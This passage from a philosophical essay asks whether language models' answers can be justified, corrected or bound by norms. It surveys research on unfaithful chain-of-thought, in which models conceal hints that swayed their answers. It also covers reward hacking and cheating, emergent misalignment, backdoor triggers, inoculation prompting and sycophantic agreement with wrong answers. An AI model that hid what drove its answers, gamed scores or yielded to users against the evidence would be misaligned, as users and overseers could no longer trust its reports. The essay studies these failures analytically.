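If that reflection shows in a speaker's later behaviour, researchers can test for it. They could correct a system, wait, and see whether it avoids the old claim, gives up what followed from it and notices when someone else relies on it. A system that failed would be bad at keeping commitments, like the chatbot in the second table. If reflection is instead an inner event, and all this behaviour could occur without it, passing the test wouldn't show that the system reflects. The exclusion would then rest on a principle about consciousness, not about whether the speaker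 answers to others.

Whether norms apply to a speaker partly depends on how others treat it. Adults treat a toddler's first words as claims and requests before she can defend them, which helps her learn to do so. People might treat chatbots the same way. Such treatment can't be enough on its own, since arguing with a thermometer would not make it a speaker, but a chatbot does change its answers in response to argument.

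In an essay on Brandom, Marchettoni suggests that talk of treating a move as correct or incorrect can be translated into talk of dispositions, without normative words. If so, a system with the right dispositions, among people with the right dispositions, would have everything it needs to participate. Brandom denies that such a translation is possible.

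## Can an AI's answer be justified, and are its stated reasons the real ones?

Suppose the chatbot tells the tourist, correctly this time, that the capital of Australia is Canberra. She asks how it knows, and it replies that Australia's parliament sits there. Asking whether the answer is justified could mean any of three questions. The first is whether there is good reason to believe that Canberra is the capital, and any atlas provides one. The second is whether the tourist is justified in relying on the chatbot, which depends on what she knows about it. The third is whether the chatbot gave the answer for a good reason, which depends on what happened inside it. The remark about parliament doesn't settle the third question, because it may be what Muhammad calls "reason-shaped prose", unconnected to whatever produced the answer.

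### Reliability, access and basing

According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Good eyesight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know anything about the process, so the theory is easy to extend to a machine, provided the machine has beliefs.

Internalists think the believer must also have access to the reasons. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, because from Norman's point of view it is only a hunch. A tourist who believes the first chatbot she ever uses is in a similar position, even if it gets 99% of capitals right. If she had first checked twenty of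 its answers in an atlas, she would have her own reason to believe it.

Reliability also depends on how one describes the process. The process behind the addition network's answer to 19 + 19 can be described as adding two numbers up to 56, which the network always does correctly, or as adding two whole numbers, which it may mostly get wrong. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is related to the puzzle about quus, since in both cases the same record of answers fits several descriptions.

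Someone can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. A juror may have heard conclusive fingerprint evidence but vote to convict because she dislikes the defendant's face. The link between a belief and the reason someone holds it is called the basing relation, and it is missing here between the juror's verdict and the fingerprint evidence. On the most common account this link is causal, so the reason must help produce or sustain the belief.

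If that account is right, researchers can test for basing by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a test on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations first represented that Dallas is in Texas and then combined this with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the activation pattern for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

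If those activations really are about Texas, the experiment is strong evidence that the model based its answer on a good reason. Boghossian would ask for more, because he thinks that someone who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it. The experiment doesn't show that the model took its premises to support its answer. But if taking premises to support a conclusion is itself a belief, it seems to need a further belief to connect it to the conclusion, and so on without end.

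### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In another of Anthropic's examples, the model's stated reason differed from what had produced its answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the total while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

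Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. The method it used and the method it described are both sound, so the answer is sound too. The explanation is mistaken because it gives a good reason for 95 that wasn't the model's reason.

Other explanations were worse. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer. By contrast, when it wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, its activations did represent the intermediate step, the square root of 64. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so the researchers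 could have missed a calculation that did take place.

A single model may give some answers for good reasons and others for bad ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments of text to compact circuits that capture a general principle. It argues that the higher mechanisms can amount to a kind of understanding, but that models use them alongside shallow shortcuts. A right answer could come from either kind of mechanism, or from several working in parallel.

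### Do models admit to using a hint?

Claude explained its sum after it had given the answer. Many current models also write step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so the answer might really be based on it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful, and together they come close to the basing relation. Each step must matter causally, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion must also depend on the reasoning.

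In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on two models in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The table gives the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, for both models in the first test and some in the second.

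| Model | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | not tested | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not tested | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | not tested | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | not tested | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | not tested | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's two scores are very different. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that his criterion for acknowledging a hint was broader. His own figures also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an overall rate of 69.7%, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models gave 82.6% for the same answers. These percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model, so neither 25% nor 74.8% is a fixed trait of a model.

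How often the reasoning mentioned the hint also depended on the kind of hint. The rate was 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 79.4% when it was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Training can make the problem worse. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

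Users often see only the final answer. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks this suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, so it would mention the hint less often even if the model weren't suppressing it.

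### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it does say, since no short text could list everything that influenced an answer. They gave hints to three small models, and by the usual test at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

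They also asked each question many times. With the hint about the professor, gemma-3-4b-it had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares.

This is a good objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but the practical problem remains. A user reads only one reply, so it doesn't help her that another attempt would have mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava also found that unmentioned hints can affect the answer partly through the chain of thought. The hint then slants the argument that leads to the answer, and a reader can follow each step without learning why the argument went that way.

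*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates these failures with three conditions. The chain of thought must determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it must change the answer. Leaving out a hint fails the second condition. An explanation that a model makes up for an answer it would have given anyway fails the third.

Other work suggests that written reasoning matters more on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into the reasoning and measures the effect on what follows, also links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty.

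Models also give unfaithful reasoning when no hints are planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model might answer "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?". *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that when models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. If nearly the same steps can come before either conclusion, they probably don't determine which one the model reaches, although similar texts can still differ in the one step that matters.

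### Can an unfaithful explanation justify an answer?

If the reader treats the explanation as an argument, it doesn't matter where the explanation came from. Anyone can add 36 and 59 in columns and see that the total is 95, however Claude reached its answer.

An unfaithful explanation is no use to someone who wants to know what produced the answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's income as the reason, when her postcode caused the rejection. Her income may justify refusing the loan, but the explanation will mislead her lawyer if he wants to know whether the bank discriminates by neighbourhood.

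Many explanations fall between these cases. A model that suggests a diagnosis may list five symptoms that support it. A doctor can check all five, but she also relies on the model not to leave out a sixth that points to another disease. If a hint led the model to the diagnosis and it then looked for symptoms that supported it, the list could be accurate and still make her too confident.

People also give reasons that weren't the causes of what they did. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices with common theories about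 why anyone would make them. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for why Claude described carrying the 1.

The shoppers were presumably sincere, so an explanation can be unfaithful without being a lie. But the comparison doesn't show that models' explanations are as trustworthy as people's. People have long experience of when to doubt one another's explanations, and a person who gives a reason can commit to acting on it in future. On the other hand, researchers can change a model's activations and compare the effects with its explanation, which psychologists can't do with a shopper.

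### Proofs written by models

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that proofs written by language models can't give proper mathematical justification, even if people or computers check them. This is surprising because the origin of an explanation should matter least for a mathematical proof, which contains everything a reader needs to check it.

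They start from the point that mathematicians want more than reliability. The Miller-Rabin test, for example, checks whether a number is prime by using randomly chosen numbers. A number that isn't prime passes one round with a probability of at most 1/4, so the probability that it passes $k$ independent rounds is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{k}$$

After 20 rounds, the test's chance of error is less than one in a trillion, which is probably lower than the chance of a mistake in a long published proof. But mathematicians don't count the test as a proof. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that this is because a proof must be "transferable", meaning that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step.

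Tanswell and Berg then adapt Kripke's puzzle to argue that a model's past answers can't guarantee its next one. They don't claim that the model follows any rule. A model might have learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. The same could be true of a person, but Tanswell and Berg think we have good reason to dismiss that possibility, because people share a biology and a culture and have long experience of agreeing with one another. Models, by contrast, already make strange mistakes that nobody can predict.

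This is a good argument against accepting a theorem on a model's word, but a weaker one against accepting a proof that someone has read. A strange concept of addition can spoil a proof only by putting a false or unjustified line in it. A reader would judge that line by what "+" means to mathematicians, regardless of what, if anything, it means to the model.

Tanswell and Berg agree that checking would be enough in principle, but they think it is largely illusory for proofs of any complexity. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement where a machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Mathematicians often judge a colleague's paper by its main idea and trust the author with routine steps. But a model can make a mistake that no competent mathematician would make, and the surrounding text will sound just as confident. As models improve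 and errors become rarer, readers find it harder to stay alert.

That makes checking difficult, but a successful check is no less valuable. A mathematician who works through a two-page proof and understands every line has the same justification as if a colleague had written it. The argument is stronger for very long proofs, but some long proofs written by people have a similar problem. The classification of finite simple groups is thousands of pages long, and even mathematicians who worked on it believe that it contains errors, though they expect that experts could fix them.

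### What a formal check covers

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof so that a program can check every step. Unlike a language model, which learns from examples, the checking program follows rules that programmers wrote.

Tanswell and Berg reply that somebody must first translate the ordinary proof into Lean, and if a language model does this, the translation is the least reliable step. The Lean version might prove a different theorem or rely on an extra assumption.

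That is a serious worry about the theorem's statement, but not about its proof. If the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended and the Lean proof uses no unwanted axioms, the proof establishes the theorem whether or not it resembles the original. A person still has to check the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Even a short statement can mislead. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Lean's minus sign therefore matches ordinary subtraction except when the ordinary result would be negative, rather like quus, which matches addition only for some numbers. Experienced users know this, but someone who didn't could easily misread a theorem.

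Tanswell and Berg also object that a computer check makes a theorem only highly probable. They compare it to the 1977 proof of the Four Colour Theorem, in which a computer went through a large number of cases. The comparison seems right, but it means their objection applies to computer proofs in general, and most mathematicians have accepted that theorem. The disagreement is then the older one between reliabilists and internalists, about whether a reliable check, such as Lean's, is enough to justify belief in a theorem or whether someone must grasp each step of the proof. Either answer applies equally to proofs written by humans and by AI.

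OpenAI has since released many proofs of this kind. In August 2026, it published its model Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to Quartz (2026), the accompanying Lean files never used "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the same model found the arguments and then translated them into Lean. Using one model for both tasks is harmless for the proofs, since the checking program applies the same rules to all of them. It is riskier for the statements, because a model that misunderstood a problem could repeat the misunderstanding in Lean.

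### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

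The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

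A Lean proof gives readers excellent reason to believe the theorem as stated in Lean. If a result has no Lean proof, readers who haven't checked it themselves have to rely on the model's general reliability, which outsiders can't yet estimate. Three withdrawals out of 722 is only 0.4%, but that counts only serious errors found within a day, and OpenAI chose which results to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help people judge how often the model succeeds, though they would also need to know how often it presented a wrong proof as correct.

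A formal check doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If that manuscript had a Lean proof, he could be justified in believing the theorem but unable to explain it or use its ideas elsewhere.

A Lean check also can't show whether a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions that other people had already published. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution. Correct Lean versions of those solutions would have passed the check, because Lean doesn't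 compare a proof with earlier publications.

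## Is training a model the same as correcting it?

Suppose the makers of the addition network add larger sums to its training set and train it until it answers 125 to 68 + 57. They might say that they have corrected the network, and they have in the sense that a watchmaker corrects a slow watch, because it now does what they want.

A teacher can correct Jones in a stronger sense. If Jones answers 115 and the teacher tells her she forgot to carry, Jones can check the columns, see that the teacher is right and change her answer for that reason. She can also refuse, and would have good reason to if she had written 125 and the teacher had misread it.

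A network cannot choose whether to accept the correction in a weight update. Its current weights affect the result, so the same example can change two networks differently, but no step in gradient descent checks whether the target is right.

Corrections have causes as well as reasons, so having causes doesn't set training updates apart. When Jones sees her mistake, connections in her brain change, and she doesn't approve those changes one by one. Her case is distinctive because whether she changes her answer depends on whether the objection is good.

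### From trained child to critic

Children can't weigh objections at first. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) traces how they learn to. It starts with pattern-governed behaviour, which Janović and Babič compare with a chatbot's output. At that stage, a child says "This is red" when she sees red things because her parents have trained her to, not because she is obeying a rule.

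The child's words can still be correct or incorrect. Sellars compares them to sorrow for someone who is bereaved, which is fitting even though nobody can decide to feel it. He calls this kind of standard an ought-to-be. Her parents know the standard and work out what they ought to do to make her behaviour meet it. In his words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." The rule therefore helps to explain what the child says before she understands it, because her parents use it to train her.

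The addition network fits this description well. Addition helps explain the network's right answers because its makers chose the training sums with addition in mind.

The child goes on to learn to talk about words as well as things, which the network never does. She can then classify what people say, draw conclusions about it and criticise it, including what she says herself. Eventually she can train herself and suggest new standards for the language. Sellars thinks she gropes towards all these abilities at once, rather than learning words for things first and words about words later, so there need be no moment at which training ends and correction begins.

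According to Sellars, adults still show the pattern-governed behaviour of the first stage. Someone who infers from "All men are mortal" that no non-mortals are men doesn't consult a rule about what she is entitled to infer. So answering straight from trained dispositions doesn't by itself make a chatbot different from people. It would be different if it couldn't criticise its answers, or if its criticism had no effect on what it did.

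Davidson thought an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly rational. Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, draws on Sellars to suggest that people are mostly rational because others have trained them to be. A learner can then stray far from a norm, because she hasn't absorbed it yet or is flouting it, and still be bound by it. But Beisecker also says we hesitate to credit a system with a mind if it never acknowledges any responsibility to the norms we apply to it, at least by adjusting after repeated failures.

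A network in training adjusts after almost every failure, so it seems to qualify too easily as something that corrects its mistakes. However, the training program detects the failure and changes the weights, so if anything corrects the mistakes, it is the network and the program together. Once the makers stop training the network, it will keep giving the wrong answer, 115, whenever someone asks the question.

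### What reward does to a network

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a network trained by reinforcement learning does not learn how well it did. The word "reward" suggests that it does, which makes reinforcement learning look more like correction than other kinds of training do.

In one of the simplest methods he has in mind, the update is

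$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,R\,\frac{\partial \ln p}{\partial w}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the action it took and $R$ is the reward. If $R$ is 1, every weight moves in the direction that makes the action more likely. If $R$ is 0, nothing moves. The reward is a multiplier in the training program's arithmetic. It isn't part of the network's input unless somebody puts it there, so a network could go through its whole training without containing anything that represents reward.

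Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever an AI agent puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led the agent to do so, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. If the agent later discovers what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it, because training has strengthened computations about trash, not about the button.

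Turner argues that favouring agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want it, because training favours everything that goes along with the reward just as strongly. If the goal is always the only red object, rewarding an agent for reaching the goal also trains it to reach red objects. The same ambiguity produced the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Some reinforcement learning methods provably find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner argues that these proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

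Turner restricted his argument to methods like the one above, and said he hadn't analysed what happens when developers pre-train a language model first. Pre-training data includes a lot of text about reward, so the model may already contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake.

He thinks a similar lesson applies to the loss. If so, it is misleading to say that a model "learned that it was wrong" just because an update made a wrong answer less likely. Training might still teach a standard. A parent's smile presumably affects an infant long before the infant understands it as approval.

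### When a label is wrong

Feedback can work as a reason only if the learner can judge the feedback to be mistaken. The safety researcher Abram Demski made this a central requirement of *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda he published in 2020. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people convey with the word "should".

Demski's main example is language. What people write is good evidence of correct usage, but it contains typos that a child has to avoid learning. Correct usage also isn't defined by what a teacher approves or a grammar book says, because teachers make mistakes and the rules we can state have exceptions. Nearly everyone still learns to speak. Demski concludes that a learner of norms can't treat any kind of feedback as perfect, and that its designers can't write down a perfect loss function.

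Suppose someone mistypes one of the addition network's training pairs as "19 + 19 = 28". The network has learned from the other sums to carry, so it gives the first digit 3 a probability of 0.99 and the digit 2 a probability of 0.005. The loss on that digit is $-\ln 0.005$, or about 5.3, instead of the 0.01 it would have been with the right label. The training program therefore pushes the network hard towards 28, and the push is stronger if the network has learned to add well. A large network may end up storing the exception. A smaller one may keep answering 38, but the loss will penalize that answer throughout training.

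Marking the label as only 90% certain doesn't help much, because the loss is then lowest when the network gives 28 a probability of 0.9. Demski thinks it is better to specify only how strongly a label counts as evidence. Suppose that, from the other sums, a learner considers 38 to be 999 times as likely as 28, and that the label counts 20 to 1 in favour of 28. The odds become

$$\frac{999}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 50$$

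so the learner still gives 38 a probability of about 98%.

Demski also wants a system to be able to reinterpret feedback. He imagines one that learns that his feedback is worse just before lunch. If several labels typed at that hour left out the carry, a learner could stop relying on their first digits but keep the last ones, since the 8 in 28 is correct. It would then have a reason for rejecting part of the label, and could reinterpret earlier labels in the same way.

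He adds that people should be able to criticise how a system reaches its answers. The network's makers might object if it got 38 from a stored table, even though 38 is correct. And no part of the system should be exempt from such criticism, including the part that handles criticism.

Arithmetic is a misleadingly easy example because a program can find every mistyped sum. No program can determine with certainty which of a rater's judgments about rudeness were mistakes.

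### Can everything be open to question?

A system that has to learn how to interpret feedback seems to need further feedback to tell whether it has learned this well. Demski tries to have the system learn all these levels of feedback at once, using a device called a quantilizer. A quantilizer takes a collection of options that are probably safe and picks at random from the best few per cent, rather than choosing the option with the highest score. With 1,000 replies written by people and a cut-off of 1%, it would pick one of the top ten. This reduces the damage from a flaw in the scoring. In Demski's design, quantilizers also choose the scoring rule, the safe collection and the cut-off for other quantilizers.

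He acknowledges that this doesn't make feedback reinterpretable, because someone still has to decide how each piece of feedback changes the system, and that decision is "fixed forever". He also worries that harmful components at the start could shape everything after them and then disappear, leaving nothing for people to criticise.

A 2021 review by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a co-author who signs as Jérémy raises further objections. One is that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction have different norms. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the agenda much. A chatbot that writes for both a tourist and a novelist has to learn which norm applies, which is another reason for it to interpret feedback carefully.

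The reviewers' objection about regress is more serious. They say that learning what people mean by their feedback restates the problem, because nobody can fully trust feedback about meaning either. If the system instead examines itself, the result depends on where it starts, and different systems may reach different conclusions about the same norms. One reader of the agenda suggested building in the assumption that feedback is an attempt to communicate. Demski replied that the system could then never get beyond that model of communication, and the reader largely agreed.

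The reviewers also noted that the agenda didn't argue that its requirements mattered for safety. Demski had addressed this in a later post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*. He argues there, among other things, that a system that met the requirements could recover from its designers' mistakes, including a badly chosen loss function.

The case of Sellars's child suggests that the regress needn't be fatal. Training has left her with dispositions to go on in certain ways, even though she has no trusted rule for interpreting every other rule. She can later question any of these dispositions, though not all at once. Her case also suggests that Demski asks for too much when he rules out a fixed loss function, because a fixed procedure can apparently produce a learner who questions her teachers. The way her brain cells strengthen their connections is presumably no more open to her criticism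 than gradient descent is to a network's.

### The same code with a different purpose

A model's earlier training can change how it generalizes from an example. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by expressing anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a control condition, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the models did not become broadly misaligned.

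Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that adding a single instruction has a similar effect. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that cheat to get a good score, and on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made it misaligned. But when they put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and left it out after training, misaligned answers became much rarer. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

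The wording mattered. The table summarises four instructions that Tan and colleagues tried with the insecure code.

| What the added instruction said | Did it prevent most of the broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often contains a subtle error | Yes |
| Users often ask the assistant to write code | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

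Tan and colleagues suggest that a fitting instruction makes the examples less surprising. Suppose a model gives a flawed piece of code a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss falls from 4.61 to 0.11, so training has much less left to change. In another experiment, they first taught a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples kept the model from learning to use Spanish generally about as well as explicitly telling it to speak Spanish did. A similar link between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

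Wichers and colleagues developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). One of their training instructions is to write code that works only on the provided test case. Africa and Holmes report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite evidence that it only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning.

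### Norms or text statistics?

The assistant wrote the same kind of code in the experimental and control conditions, but in one it betrayed the user and in the other it did as the user asked. Because training had different effects in the two conditions, one could draw the strong conclusion that a causal account of training must mention how the model represents the norm that the assistant broke.

A deflationary reply is that the account only needs to mention statistics about text. In training text, someone who slips flaws into another person's code is probably more likely to say malicious things elsewhere than a teacher who demonstrates the flaws. A model that has learned this correlation will change differently when trained on each case, whether or not it represents a norm.

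Some of the evidence supports the reply. Training GPT-4.1 on tastes that break no moral rule, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorders, also made it misaligned. Africa and Holmes cite research that attributes part of the benefit of inoculation to using a fixed instruction, whatever it says. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misaligned behaviour to an invented token and found that negating the instruction often still triggered the behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs.

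But wording alone doesn't explain everything. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, describes models whose fine-tuning could lead them to identify as Hitler. During training, the researchers added an instruction to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might have. Afterwards, none of the models identified as Hitler without the instruction, while 90% did with it. The behaviour did not appear when the researchers deleted "well-known" or "20th-century" from the instruction, but it did with some paraphrases that kept the meaning. After training with a different instruction, even prompts that seemed unrelated could trigger it.

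*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares two ways of predicting which prompts will revive a suppressed behaviour. The similarity between a prompt's activations and those of the training instruction was a better predictor than measures based only on the text. The model's internal states therefore help predict when the behaviour will return, but they might represent a topic or a tone rather than a norm.

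An experiment at OpenAI suggests that tone may contribute to misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They looked for features, meaning directions in the model's activations, that made misaligned answers more likely. Several were close to words such as "immoral" and "fraudulent", which suggests that information about wrongdoing played a part. But the feature with the strongest effect, which they called "provocative", responded to heated political writing. Strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned behaviour by 53%.

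The deflationary reply is right that these experiments don't require a model to be bound by a norm. But if the "text statistics" include which acts people condemn, and in what circumstances, then a model that tracks them has information about norms, and a causal account may well need to mention that information. A model can have it without being bound by the norms, just as a spy can learn a country's etiquette without accepting that it applies to her.

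The models also don't seem to take anything as a reason to change. Inoculation teaches a model when to produce a behaviour without teaching it what is wrong with that behaviour. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open models on reckless advice, for example about extreme sports, and on other unwanted traits. When they used a version of inoculation with an ordinary English instruction, typing that instruction again after training made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the settings where the test was informative. When they used a specially trained token that users can't type, the figure was at most 8%. They conclude that their method hides the harmful behaviour instead of deleting it. A pupil who had understood why something was wrong wouldn't start doing it again because someone repeated a sentence from the lesson.

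### Explanations and examples

Training can also include an explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that contained a secret trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code that didn't. From the examples alone, the model learned to give misaligned answers whenever the trigger appeared. The trigger lost most of its effect when the researchers added an instruction during training saying that the assistant was evil only if the user's message contained "an unusual token". An instruction saying only that the assistant was evil weakened the trigger much less. The examples were the same each time, so the instruction changed what the model learned from them.

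Tan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that explanatory labels in pre-training text can improve a model's later behaviour, and that removing explanatory context from training data made a model cheat more.

These explanations describe behaviour without giving a reason why it is good or bad. A principle such as "don't put hidden flaws in people's code, because they will rely on it" could in theory cover cases that no example covers, but training on it would still change the model through the same kind of update. This training would count as more than shaping if the model could then use the principle to judge new cases and to notice when one of its own examples violated it.

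Examples remain useful even then, because people can rarely state a norm completely. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that unwanted behaviour can survive inoculation under unrelated prompts, and that inoculation can also hinder behaviour the developers want. Both problems shrank when the researchers added a small set of clean examples in varied contexts, which showed where the good behaviour should continue without the bad.

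### Correction in conversation

When the tourist tells the chatbot that Australia's capital is Canberra and not Sydney, the model's weights don't change. But the exchange may be closer to correction than any weight update, because the chatbot can accept or reject her objection. She could test whether it treats her objection as a reason by falsely insisting that the capital is Melbourne. If it apologises just as readily, its first apology wasn't much of a correction.

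Willingness to change is a poor measure of how well a model responds to correction. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 out of 100 questions right, a user objects to every answer, and a chatbot that gives up a wrong answer always finds the right one. The first chatbot gives up 90% of its answers, right or wrong. It keeps 8 right answers and corrects 18 wrong ones, so it ends with 26 right. The second gives up only 10% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so it ends with 86 right. The first chatbot changed 90 answers and the second changed 22, but the first would have kept its score of 80 if it had ignored the user.

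Models can agree with a user's wrong answer even when they can solve the problem themselves. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant agrees with users' wrong answers about greatest common divisors. Their method failed to prevent the habit. The resulting version of Qwen3.6-27B solved 96.5% of such problems, but affirmed a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time. For a version of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the figures were 98.7% and 18.1%. Researchers had deliberately trained these models on bad examples, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot agrees with wrong answers. The same data did not make a third model, Gemma-4-31B, agree with wrong answers, so the effect of the examples also depends on the model.

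A model may yield to an objection for reasons unrelated to the objection's merits. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The "provocative" feature again had the strongest effect, and strengthening it increased such endorsements by 40%. A model that agrees with someone because of a feature for heated rhetoric isn't responding to that person's evidence.

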